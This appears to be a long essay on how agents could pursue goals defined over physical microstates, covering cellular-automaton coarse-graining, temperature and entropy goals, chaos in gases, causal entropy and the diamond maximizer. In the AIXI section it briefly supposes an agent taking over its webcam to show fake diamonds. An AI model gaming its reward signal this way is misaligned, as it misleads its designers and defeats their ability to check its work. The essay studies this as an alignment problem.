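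These limits matter less for the live-cell goal than they might seem to. Wolpert points out that people usually want to know particular things, and that for any single quantity, some device infers it. His devices are mathematical objects, though, so this doesn't show that anyone could build the right one out of cells. He also argues that a prediction can sometimes take its own effects into account, since control theory routinely deals with such effects. An agent can look for a plan whose predicted result still comes true after the agent has predicted it.

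### Containing a description of oneself

It may sound as if an agent could not even contain a full description of its own program, but it can. A quine is a program that prints its own text. It works by using one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as data. An English version is:

Print two copies of the following, the second in quotes: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotes:"

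Following this instruction produces the instruction itself. The logician Stephen Kleene generalised this trick in his recursion theorem. For any computation that takes a program's text as input, some program performs that computation on its own text. The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea in his design for a self-reproducing machine in a cellular automaton. The machine builds its offspring from a blueprint, then copies the blueprint into the offspring.

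This is compatible with the counting argument because the blueprint describes one design. It doesn't separately represent every state the machine and its surroundings might be in, and it leaves out whatever the machine's memory later contains.

An agent also can't learn its decisions early just by having its own program. If it simulates itself, the simulated agent will start a simulation too, and so on. No general method can find every program's output before the program produces it, because a program could apply the method to its own text, wait for the forecast and output the opposite. The method would either be wrong about this program or fail to finish in time. Some programs are still easy to predict, such as one that counts to a million and then always prints "yes".

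### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its outcome. Finding its state after a million steps requires running all million steps or doing an equivalent amount of computation. Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature and explain why complex systems are hard to predict.

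The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld note in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that the definition is somewhat loose, because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. They use undecidability instead, which is more precise. A question is undecidable if no algorithm is guaranteed to answer it in every case. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, and on an unlimited grid it is undecidable whether a given starting pattern will eventually die out.

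The live-cell goal is decidable because it fixes a step T, so anyone with the starting state can run the rule T times and count the live cells. But an agent inside the universe simulates it much more slowly than it runs, because each logic gate in the agent's computer consists of many cells and takes many steps to operate. If no shortcut exists, the agent would finish an exact forecast of a region its own size long after the event.

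### Coarse-graining cellular automata

An agent may not need an exact forecast. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether irreducible systems become predictable when the forecast includes less detail. They used the simplest cellular automata, each a single row of cells with values of 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

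Their method divides the row into groups of N cells and replaces each group with one coarse cell. A projection P decides which symbol each group becomes, and it has to give some different groups the same symbol, so that detail is lost. They then look for a simpler automaton B that reproduces the coarse picture of the original automaton A. For every starting row a, it must satisfy

P(A run for N steps on a) = B run for one step on P(a).

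Running the system and then coarse-graining it must give the same result as coarse-graining it first and then running it. If two rows look the same after projection but have different coarse futures, the attempt fails, and one has to try another group size or projection.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, including some of the most complex. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetrical variants. They did not know whether this failure had a deep cause, but by 2006 they suspected that they had only lacked the computing power.

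Rule 146 shows how much simpler a coarse version can be. Its behaviour looks random, and a small change to the starting row can spread without limit. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and set the coarse cell to 1 only if all three were 1. The result follows rule 128, under which runs of 1s steadily shrink from the ends. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

For rule 110, which can carry out any computation, the evidence is weaker. *Prediction*, a 2010 work on the limits of forecasting, reports that coarse-graining makes this rule "relatively simple and predictable". But the coarse version that Israeli and Goldenfeld found records only whether a group of five cells reads 01010. Rule 110 never produces this sequence, so the coarse version correctly predicts that any instance in the starting row will be gone by the next step. A better example is a 14-state automaton,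 also capable of any computation, whose coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure. However, the original design left part of that automaton's rule open, and the result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in.

Their results show that a system can be irreducible in full detail and still have predictable large-scale features. Whether this helps an agent depends on its goal. In the coarse version of rule 146, a 0 can stand for a group with zero, one or two live cells, so an agent that wanted many live cells could predict the coarse version perfectly and still not know how many there were. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next place is empty. One coarse version of it records whether each pair of places holds zero, one or two cars. An agent that wanted as many cars as possible on a certain stretch of road could use this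 version because it preserves the number of cars.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a coarse description is partly subjective, because the system determines which projections work but the observer chooses among them. An agent with a physics-level goal has less choice than a physicist, because it needs a projection that preserves its score. Numerical experiments suggest that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, but many of these are as uninformative as the one for rule 110. The experiments covered only one-dimensional automata, so they don't show which features of the Game of Life are predictable.

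### Steering a large region

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asks whether a small pattern could control a much larger region. In the example, a designer chooses the starting state of a 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ square of cells in one corner of a 10³⁰ × 10³⁰ grid. The rest of the grid starts out random, and the designer doesn't see it. The aim is to make the whole grid look like a smiley face after a certain number of steps.

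The target has to be a macrostate. The designer's square has 10⁴⁰ cells, which allow 2^(10⁴⁰) possible settings, while the whole grid has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states. For any given filling of the other cells, each setting leads to exactly one final state, so nearly all exact final states are out of reach. Some states, including some that look like a smiley face, have no possible predecessor and can never arise after the start. Flint therefore accepts any of the enormous number of microstates that closely resemble a shape that is simple to describe, such as a smiley face.

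Even then, no design can succeed with every filling. If the opposite corner contains the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees and the rest is empty, the grid will keep that rotational symmetry forever, so it can never become a smiley face, which lacks it. A random filling might also contain a rival agent, though this would be extremely rare. Flint revised the question to require success with at least 99% of fillings.

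No one knows whether any pattern could do this. Most machines in the Game of Life stop working if a single stray cell touches them. Flint thinks an AI built from cells might succeed by sensing and responding to its surroundings, and he proposes that any successful pattern would have to work in a recognisably AI-like way. Dave Greene replied that experiments up to October 2021 had made it look much more likely that random debris could be cleared reliably.

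Another commenter, itaibn0, doubted that the pattern would need to be intelligent. A random region should settle into much the same debris everywhere, so one clearing method would work across the whole grid, and a clever designer could build it in from the start. Such a pattern could produce the smiley face without evaluating or estimating anything, and would have the goal only in the descriptive sense.

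A positive answer might not carry over to real physics. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that our physics appears to be reversible, so different states never turn into the same state. In the Game of Life, many random patterns can become the same empty space. In a reversible world, clearing a region only moves its disorder somewhere else, so an agent could succeed only under favourable conditions, such as mostly empty surroundings.

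## Keeping a room warm: goals about temperature and entropy

In the Game of Life, the designer who wanted a smiley face had to accept any of an enormous number of similar microstates. De Blanc's goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, such as a room at 20 °C, can by definition be met by many microstates. No single atom has a temperature, and an agent has to discard nearly all the information in a microstate to calculate one for the room. The goal therefore depends on a summary of the microstate, even though it mentions only physical quantities and so looks like one of the goals that Tegmark expects to stay well-defined.

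### The coarse-graining inside the goal

An ordinary room of 30 cubic metres holds about 7.5 × 10²⁶ molecules. If x is the microstate of this air, the goal has the form

U(x) = u(f(x)).

The function f maps the microstate to a macrostate, which here is one number, the temperature. The function u then scores that number, for instance by giving −(T − 20)², which is highest at exactly 20 °C. For a gas with one kind of molecule, of mass m, f is

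T = (m / 3k) × the average of |v − v̄|²,

where T is in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, v is a molecule's velocity and v̄ is the average velocity of the gas around it.

The formula has to subtract v̄ because a gas doesn't get hotter by moving as a whole. Without the subtraction, the air in the cabin of an airliner flying at 250 metres per second would count as about 70 degrees hotter than it is. But calculating v̄ requires choosing how large a region to average over. If the region is the whole room, a draught counts as heat. If it contains only one molecule, v̄ equals v and the temperature is always zero. Any size well between these extremes gives practically the same temperature, but the choice is still a coarse-graining that the microstate doesn't determine.

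Entropy depends on coarse-graining even more directly. Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate. If every microstate counts as its own macrostate, W is 1 and the entropy is always zero. If all microstates belong to a single macrostate, the entropy is at its maximum and never changes. Between these extremes, the same gas at the same moment has different entropies under different choices of f.

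### Who chooses f

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore reject some physicists' conclusion that entropy merely measures an observer's ignorance. If it did, they argue, an ice cube would melt once someone knew little enough about it. They also reject the opposite view, that physics alone picks out the macrostates. If it did, there would be one correct level of description, yet physicists successfully describe the same fluid by its overall temperature, by its local densities and flows, or by the distribution of its molecules' speeds.

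In their own answer, the observer makes a subjective choice of which measurable quantities to predict, and the dynamics of the system then determines the rest objectively. The chosen quantities are often not enough to predict their own future values. A magnet's response to an applied field, for example, depends on the fields applied to it earlier. The observer can fix this by recording the earlier fields or by also measuring the present magnetisation. It keeps refining its description in this way, and dropping distinctions that make no difference to its predictions, until the present description contains everything in the past observations that helps to predict the chosen quantities. Shalizi and Moore show that for any initial choice there is a unique coarsest description with this property.

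Shalizi and Moore sum up their position by saying that "Nature has no preferred questions", but a goal is one way to make the initial choice of what to predict. An agent that wants the room at 20 °C has to predict the air temperature. The present air temperature isn't enough for this, because a room with cold walls cools faster than one with warm walls, so the agent also tracks the walls, the heater and the weather outside. Its world model becomes more detailed, while its utility function still takes only the air temperature as input.

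Specifying a gas's energy takes far less information than specifying its microstate. Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, where the internal energy still fluctuates slightly. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of these help to predict it a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of these help to predict it even a nanosecond later.

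In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) and the alignment researcher John Wentworth discuss whether the usefulness of a concept such as pressure depends on one's goals. Wentworth puts more weight on the physics. He thinks chaos erases most of the information about a system before that information can affect anything elsewhere, and that useful concepts summarise what is left.

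### How fast errors grow in air

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Schwartz (2021), in *Lecture 3*, of a Harvard course on statistical mechanics, estimates how fast this happens in a gas by treating the molecules as hard spheres of radius R that travel an average distance ℓ between collisions. If a molecule is off its expected line by a tiny distance d when it hits another, its new direction is wrong by an angle of about d/R. By the next collision this has put it off its line by about (ℓ/R) × d. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by ℓ/R, and after N collisions an initial error δθ₀ in the molecule's direction has become

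δθ_N ≈ (ℓ/R)ᴺ × δθ₀.

Schwartz rounds ℓ/R, the ratio of a molecule's path between collisions to its radius, to 1,000. With more typical values for air, a path of 70 nanometres and a radius of 0.2 nanometres, the ratio is 350. An error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ radians in a molecule's direction then grows until the direction is completely unpredictable after about 40 collisions, which take about six nanoseconds.

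Errors this small matter because nothing can shield a gas from gravity. Schwartz imagines a flea on the other side of the universe moving by a thousandth of a millimetre, and estimates that once the gravitational effect arrived, it would completely change a molecule's path after 33 collisions. The estimate is rough because it gives the flea the mass of a human arm and ignores that a distant body pulls neighbouring molecules almost equally, which moves them together without changing how they collide. Correcting both errors makes the initial deflection about 10⁴⁰ times smaller but delays the result by only 13 or 14 collisions.

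A better-known version, usually credited to the physicist Michael Berry, replaces the flea with a single electron at the edge of the universe. Hammett takes this version from a textbook exercise by the astrophysicist Thanu Padmanabhan and puts the number of collisions at about 60.

More precise measurement hardly helps. To predict one molecule's path for a full second, an agent would need its starting position to about 18 billion decimal places, along with equally precise data on everything that could disturb it. Computer simulations of a gas have the same problem. *How does the evolution become irreversible?* describes a simulation that stores each number to 15 digits. If someone reverses all the velocities, the simulated molecules should retrace their paths, but they fail to do so after an average of about two collisions each.

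These calculations treat molecules as classical spheres, and quantum mechanics complicates the argument. *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) explains that an isolated quantum system cannot be chaotic in the strict sense. Its example is Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically. If Hyperion were isolated, quantum effects would begin to calm its tumbling after about 37 years, but sunlight constantly disturbs its quantum state and restores the classical behaviour. The air in a room isn't isolated either, because it touches the walls and absorbs and emits heat radiation.

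### What this does to a planner

Suppose an agent wants one marked molecule to be in a certain cubic centimetre of the room a week from now. The room contains 30 million cubic centimetres, so the molecule has about a one in 30 million chance of being there whether the agent waves its arms or sits still. The agent's actions change where the molecule ends up, but it can't predict how, so they all have the same expected value.

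The same reasoning applies to any utility function U over exact microstates. Let Ū(M) be the average of U over all the microstates in macrostate M. Once chaos has spread the agent's uncertainty evenly over the microstates within each macrostate, the expected value of an action a is

E[U | a] ≈ the sum over all M of P(M | a) × Ū(M).

The action affects expected utility only through the probabilities of the macrostates. An agent that cares about every molecule will therefore plan exactly like an agent whose goal is Ū, which depends only on the macrostate. If U varies greatly within each macrostate but has almost the same average in all of them, as with the marked molecule, nearly all actions are equally good. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to discard parts of its utility function that never affect its decisions, and this would apply to almost everything in U.

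A quantity with only two possible values can be just as unpredictable as an exact position. The online question *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* describes a forecaster who knows the position and velocity of every atom in a mole of argon, except that one atom's position is uncertain by one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres). The forecaster has to say which half of the box will hold more atoms 20 seconds later. The person asking thought this couldn't be done, while another user expected more than 99.999% accuracy. According to one reply, the forecaster could predict only the typical size of the imbalance, which for independent atoms is about 4 × 10¹¹, out of 3 × 10²³ on each side. If that reply is right, an agent that wanted more atoms on the left would have to put in a partition or pump gas across, because no small push would have a predictable effect.

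Chaos does not amplify errors in every quantity. Collisions move energy between molecules but change neither the total energy nor the number of molecules. The room's energy changes only through the heater, the walls and the windows, at rates an agent can estimate. Chaos even helps make the goal meaningful. As the University of Maryland's *A Frankenstein of Order and Chaos* explains, the chaotic motion of the molecules allows them to fill a room and settle at a single temperature.

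### The renormalization group

An agent that plans with macrostates still needs laws for them, but these laws don't depend on most details of how molecules interact. The renormalization group, a method that Leo Kadanoff, Kenneth Wilson and other physicists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, explains why. It coarse-grains a system repeatedly and tracks how the strength of each interaction changes at every round.

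The simplest example is a row of tiny magnets, or spins, that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to align, with a strength K that compares the energy of alignment with the energy of thermal motion. Now remove every second spin by averaging over both of its possible directions. The remaining spins behave like a new row with a different strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

Since tanh K is always less than 1, squaring it makes it smaller. If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013 over four rounds. By then each remaining spin stands for 16 original ones, and neighbours hardly influence each other. If K starts at 0.5, it approaches zero too, so the two rows look alike from far enough away despite their different microscopic physics.

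More complicated systems have many kinds of interaction. Most shrink as the scale increases, and physicists call these irrelevant. The few that grow, called relevant, control the large-scale behaviour. This is why certain magnets and boiling liquids follow the same mathematical laws near their critical points, where two phases of a substance become indistinguishable, even though their atoms interact quite differently.

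Similarly, the forces between air molecules in a room affect the air's large-scale flow only through a few numbers, such as its viscosity and heat conductivity. Shalizi and Moore mention lattice gases, which are cellular automata in which particles hop around a grid. Physicists have derived the equations of fluid flow from these models. An agent could therefore be badly wrong about molecules and still heat a room competently. If it later modeled the air as quantum fields instead of classical atoms, it would have to restate f, which de Blanc's translation procedure is meant to do, but it could keep u and most of its practical knowledge about heaters.

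The renormalization group shows that large-scale laws are insensitive to small-scale detail. This doesn't extend to particular events, because chaos can amplify a tiny disturbance until it affects the weather. Hammett remarks that butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July, but they might move a rainy day from the 30th to the 28th. An agent that wants a certain average temperature over the summer can ignore the butterflies, but one that wants a dry afternoon on a particular date next year would need to account for them and has no way to do so.

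### Crystals and quantum computers

The case for coarse-graining so far rests on the behaviour of gases, but some other systems allow much finer control. In a crystal, neighbouring atoms hold each other near fixed sites. A small push makes an atom vibrate, but the disturbance spreads through the crystal as heat instead of growing, and the atom usually stays at its site. In 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a microscope to spell out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a cold nickel surface. A goal about where each atom sits made sense for them, and they could check whether they had achieved it.

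Even this goal doesn't specify the complete microstate, because the atoms vibrate around their sites and the letters don't depend on how. Quantum computers come closer to controlling one. Their builders isolate a set of quantum bits, or qubits, well enough to steer their joint quantum state. The isolation doesn't last, so the machine also needs error correction, which spreads the information in one ideal qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures whether groups of physical qubits still agree in certain ways, without revealing the stored information, and uses the results to undo errors before they accumulate. The state of each ideal qubit is again a coarse description of many physical qubits, though one that its designers built to be controllable.

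Glass lies between a gas and a crystal. Shalizi and Moore discuss glass and spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with a similar structure. High energy barriers confine such a material to a small part of its possible states, and it moves among those states at rates ranging from very fast to geologically slow. Its temperature therefore doesn't predict its future, and an agent would have to track a very large number of other variables. How much detail an agent can usefully keep about a system depends on how quickly the system's past stops affecting its behavior.

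This changes the conclusion about agents that care about exact positions. Most things such an agent could do to the air in a room have the same expected value, but freezing the air has a different one, because the agent could at least keep each molecule in the solid where it wanted it. Nitrogen solidifies at about −210 °C, so the room would be useless to anyone who wanted it at 20 °C.

### Entropy as a goal

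Another possible goal about physics is to maximise entropy, which is easy to estimate once someone has fixed the macrostates. Heat Q flowing into a room at absolute temperature T raises the room's entropy by Q/T. A one-kilowatt heater running for an hour in a room at 20 °C adds 3.6 million joules, which raises the entropy by about 12,300 joules per kelvin, or 1.3 × 10²⁷ bits. The agent needs only an electricity meter and a thermometer to work this out.

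If the agent could choose the macrostates itself, it could raise the entropy by merging them. If entropy measured the agent's own ignorance, it could raise the entropy by throwing away its thermometer. The goal therefore has to refer to a fixed f that doesn't depend on what the agent knows. A goal with no coarse-graining also fails, because the entropy of a closed system would stay constant and there would be nothing to maximise. Schwartz cites Liouville's theorem, by which the set of microstates compatible with an observer's initial knowledge keeps the same total volume as a closed classical system evolves. The set breaks up into ever finer fragments, but its volume grows only if the observer blurs them together.

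Tegmark lists coarse-grained entropy among the physical quantities that an AI could maximise. He sees little reason to want an AI to pursue this goal, because a closed system moves towards maximum entropy by itself and, without gravity, ends up as a uniform and unchanging universe. With gravity included, the goal would favour turning matter into black holes, which have enormous entropy.

### Causal entropy

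Tegmark's list also includes causal entropy, which measures how many different futures are open to a system. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, define it by treating whole paths as microstates. A macrostate consists of all the paths of duration τ that begin at the same present state X, and its causal entropy is

S_c(X, τ) = −k × the sum over all paths of Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X).

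They then apply a force that pushes the system towards states with higher causal entropy. A second free parameter, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force.

In their simulations, this force moved a particle to the centre of its box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In a puzzle about tool use, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. In another puzzle, two discs pulled a string together to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that adaptive behaviour in general might arise this way. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presented the idea as a possible explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence could arise.

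An agent pursuing causal entropy needs a probability for each path, so it needs a model of the system and of whatever disturbs it. It can't list all the paths, but Wissner-Gross and Freer propose sampling possible futures from a learned model. The agent also needs a value for τ. In their examples, interesting behaviour appeared only when τ was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. If the system and its surroundings are deterministic, each state has only one future and the force vanishes. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle as a claim about what we know of a system's future path, starting from maximum ignorance. On that reading, causal entropy has the same weakness as ordinary entropy defined by the agent's own knowledge.

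Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the formula doesn't produce the reported behaviour. If a walker tosses a fair coin to choose left or right at each step, ten steps have 2¹⁰ equally likely paths. That is ten bits of entropy wherever the walker starts, so no starting place is better than another. Kappen proves the same for any system of this general type whose random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, as they are in Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples, provided that time advances in discrete steps. Their walls reflect the particle, and he argues that a reflected path is just the mirror image of the path without the wall. Walls that absorbed the particle could make a difference. He allows that hidden variables might explain the two puzzles, though not the particle or the pole.

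In continuous time, the path entropy becomes infinite. One can instead measure how much the paths differ from those of a reference system, and Kappen grants that this might yield the reported force. But the result depends on the reference system, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. If Kappen is right, causal entropy isn't yet a well-defined goal, even though Tegmark lists it among the goals guaranteed to stay well-defined.

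Causal entropy is also hard to apply to a real room. Wissner-Gross and Freer measure the diversity of paths over all parts of the system, which works in their simulations because these contain only a few moving objects. A room also contains air. By Shalizi and Moore's estimate, a cubic centimetre of argon generates about 3.3 × 10²⁰ bits of new uncertainty every nanosecond, whereas a free choice among a thousand plans contributes about ten bits. Unless some f removes the molecules from the count, an agent that maximised causal entropy would gain far more by acquiring extra gas than by keeping its options open.

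## Making as much diamond as possible

Many goals are about objects, and an agent pursuing one has to find those objects in its model of the world. An agent that keeps a room warm, by contrast, needs only a summary of the air, such as its temperature. In AI alignment, the usual example of an agent with a goal about objects is the diamond maximizer, an imagined agent that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Diamond has a short definition in terms of atoms, so if the agent fails, the complexity of human values can't be the reason.

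Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, measures the amount of diamond by counting carbon atoms covalently bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any atom with six protons in its nucleus counts as carbon, regardless of how many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bound this way, measured along each atom's own path through spacetime. One atom bound this way for a thousand years adds as much utility as a thousand atoms bound for one year each.

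Whether an atom counts depends only on its close neighbours, so the agent can estimate its score by adding up expected values region by region. The definition also covers a few things that nobody would call diamond, such as the central carbon atom in a molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, which is bound to the other four carbon atoms. This does little harm, because nearly every atom in a diamond crystal counts, so the agent would score about five times as much by making the same carbon into diamond. Arbital leaves the exact meaning of "bound" open, as long as the definition is precise and has no unforeseen maximum at something people wouldn't recognise as diamond.

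### Finding diamonds inside a prediction program

In the simplest version of the puzzle, the agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a computer separate from the rest of the world, and is the only agent of its kind. The main remaining difficulty is how the goal refers to diamonds, which is the subject of Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is the natural starting point. It considers all the programs that could be producing its observations, keeps those that have predicted correctly so far, and uses them to choose the action with the highest expected reward. A variant called AIXI-tl considers only programs that are shorter than *l* bits and run in less than time *t*, so a large enough finite computer could run it. Both versions use only the programs' predictions of observations and rewards, and ignore everything else inside them.

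To make AIXI maximize diamond, its designers would have to replace the reward with an amount of diamond, but no general rule extracts that amount from a program that successfully predicts AIXI's observations. The program might contain an atom-by-atom model of the world in an unknown format. Arbital also describes a program that simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and then predicts AIXI's next observation. In that case, the designers would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts and hope that it had already calculated how much diamond exists around AIXI. Rewarding AIXI for seeing diamonds through a webcam wouldn't work, because AIXI could build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

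### An agent that can believe only in atoms

The designers could instead allow only programs whose contents they understand. Arbital describes hypothetical designers who know about atoms but not nuclei and build an agent called AIXI-atomic. Every hypothesis it can consider is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms. The simulation represents each carbon atom as a type-6 object, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

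To keep other problems out, the example assumes that the simulated atoms can reproduce everything the designers have observed so far, and that AIXI-atomic can work out from any simulated universe what its own webcam would show. AIXI-atomic gives each universe a probability and revises these probabilities as observations come in. For each possible action, it runs the universes forward, counts the diamond in each and averages the results. It applies its utility function to complete microstates, which an embedded agent can't do, so it holds its goal in the sense of evaluation.

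AIXI-atomic goes wrong when it sees the results of experiments on nuclei and quantum effects. Indivisible atoms wouldn't produce these results directly, but they can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The simplest atomic universe that fits the evidence therefore contains an enormous computer made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. AIXI-atomic concludes that the diamonds it sees are only part of the simulation. They contain no type-6 objects, so they add nothing to its score. It tries instead to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. No such universe exists, and Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

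One can describe this failure as a false belief or as a strange preference. The expected utility of an action *a* is

E[U | a] = P(atoms) · E[U | a, atoms] + P(quarks) · E[U | a, quarks],

where "atoms" means that atoms are fundamental and "quarks" means that they consist of smaller particles. AIXI-atomic gives the second possibility zero probability, so the second term vanishes. Another agent might believe in quarks but assign the same utility to everything that could happen in a universe made of them. Its second term would be a constant, which doesn't affect the choice between actions. Arbital concludes that the two agents would behave identically, so AIXI-atomic in effect cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

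AIXI-atomic shows that an agent with unlimited computing power can still fail to achieve a physics-level goal if its physics is wrong. More evidence doesn't help, because the agent treats each new result as more detail about what the giant computer must be simulating. De Blanc's temperature agent lost the input to its utility function when it adopted a new ontology, whereas AIXI-atomic can't adopt one. Its goal therefore stays well-defined, which Tegmark valued in physical goals, but no longer has anything to do with the diamonds its designers wanted.

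Designers today could write the goal in terms of quantum fields, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and the goal would fail in the same way if they turned out to consist of something more fundamental.

A commenter on the article calls the problem an artifact of the toy example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand, which the commenter considers a dead end for any real system. An agent that had learned a concept from experience could use the same process to learn what the concept refers to under new physics. More likely, its beliefs about the concept would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. This objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build something like AIXI-atomic. The lesson about computing power still holds, because the commenter's solution depends on how the agent learns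 concepts, not on how fast it computes. The commenter also accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

### Models with several levels

A bounded diamond maximizer couldn't model the world atom by atom. According to Arbital, it would probably use a multi-level model that represents wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. It would know that an airliner consists of atoms without representing each one. It would probably have to restate its goal long before it discovered any new physics, because it would keep finding more efficient ways to represent diamonds.

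The article reports that nobody had proposed a formal way to do probability theory with multi-level models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. It suggests starting with two levels. The agent would fill in the lower level only where it needed to, and would use evidence to update the probabilities of different two-level models.

Researchers have since worked out parts of such a theory. One part, causal abstraction, specifies when a coarse model can safely stand in for a detailed one. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), this requires a map from the detailed variables to the coarse ones, and matching interventions in the two models must have consistent effects. Suppose a detailed model tracks every atom in a stone and a coarse one tracks only its weight. Cutting the stone in the detailed model and then adding up the weights of the atoms in each piece should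 give the same results as making the cut in the coarse model. Israeli and Goldenfeld's test for cellular automata was similar, but it covered only systems left to run by themselves, and an agent also needs to know what happens when it acts.

Few coarse models would pass this test exactly, so *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) measure how far a coarse model disagrees with the detailed one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) deals with cases where one coarse action stands for several detailed actions with different effects. Heating a diamond to 1,000 °C is such an action, because the diamond burns in air but survives in a vacuum. Most earlier definitions of causal abstraction don't apply in these cases, and Xia and Bareinboim propose a more general one that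 does.

Another part of the theory concerns whether a concept in one model has a counterpart in another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Its value can be worked out from any one part of the observed system, and once that value is known, learning about one part doesn't help predict the others. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Every large chunk has the same temperature, and given that temperature, knowing the details of one chunk doesn't help predict the details of another.

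If Alice's variable meets both conditions, and Bob's variables explain every connection between the parts, then Bob's variables determine the value of Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker conditions on Alice's variable guarantee this, and that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. They also note that a system may have no natural latent.

The crystal structure of a diamond is probably close to a natural latent, since any small chip of the stone reveals it. The number of atoms in the whole stone is not close to one, because a chip doesn't show how big the rest is. The theorem may therefore help explain how the concept of diamond could survive a change in physics, but the agent would still need a way to measure the amount of diamond.

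These definitions mostly help compare models that someone already has. By themselves, they don't specify how an agent should assign probabilities to multi-level models or choose which level to use for a decision. They also don't specify how a utility function should work across levels, which a bounded diamond maximizer would need.

### Weighing a diamond

People already combine levels in this way without a general theory. Suppose the agent puts a 0.2-gram diamond on a scale. A mole of ordinary carbon, which is 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, weighs 12.01 grams, so the stone contains about

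(0.2 / 12.01) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 1.0 × 10²² atoms.

A laboratory balance accurate to a tenth of a milligram gives the weight to within one part in 2,000. Surface atoms don't count because they have fewer than four carbon neighbours, but they make up only about one atom in seven million in a cube of this weight. Impurities matter more, because a nitrogen atom in the crystal doesn't count and neither do the carbon atoms bound to it. The estimate should still be within a percent or two for most natural stones.

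The agent has done all this without evaluating any microstates. Based on diamond's entropy at room temperature, recording the stone's complete microstate would take about 4 × 10²¹ bits. Almost all of those bits would describe how the atoms vibrate, which doesn't affect the score as long as the bonds hold.

Weight alone doesn't show that the stone is diamond. A gram of graphite scores practically nothing, because each carbon atom in it is bound to only three others. The agent can check by weighing the stone again in water to find its density, which is about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre for diamond and about 2.2 for graphite. Density is another large-scale measurement that provides information about how the atoms are bound.

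The agent can hold this goal in the sense of estimation, as long as its number estimates how many atoms there are rather than expressing a weight in different units. As with the iron atoms in the crate, it can't hold the goal in the sense of evaluation.

Two diamonds of equal weight can reveal whether an agent cares about atoms or weight. Suppose one is pure carbon-12 and the other is pure carbon-13, which has an extra neutron in each atom. The carbon-13 diamond contains about 8% fewer atoms. An agent that cares about atoms will prefer the carbon-12 diamond once it learns this, while an agent that cares about weight will be indifferent. The first agent will also change its calculation if it learns it has been using the wrong weight for an atom.

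This also makes the descriptive sense informative, because if we say the agent wants more atoms, we can predict which stone it will choose and what it will do about a faulty scale. The goal is therefore about atoms in both senses, and the agent's knowledge of how weight, density and atoms are related links the goal to atoms.

### Carbon-14

Before anyone knew about neutrons, a diamond maximizer could have treated carbon as a single kind of atom. If it then learned about carbon-14, which has eight neutrons instead of carbon-12's six, it would have to decide whether carbon-14 counted. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, which is a reason to include it, but its extra mass and radioactivity might be reasons to exclude it.

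Arbital's definition includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but whoever wrote it already knew about isotopes. An agent whose goal was written before isotopes were known couldn't determine whether carbon-14 counts by studying it more closely. It would learn how carbon-14 differs from other carbon, but not whether the difference should matter to it.

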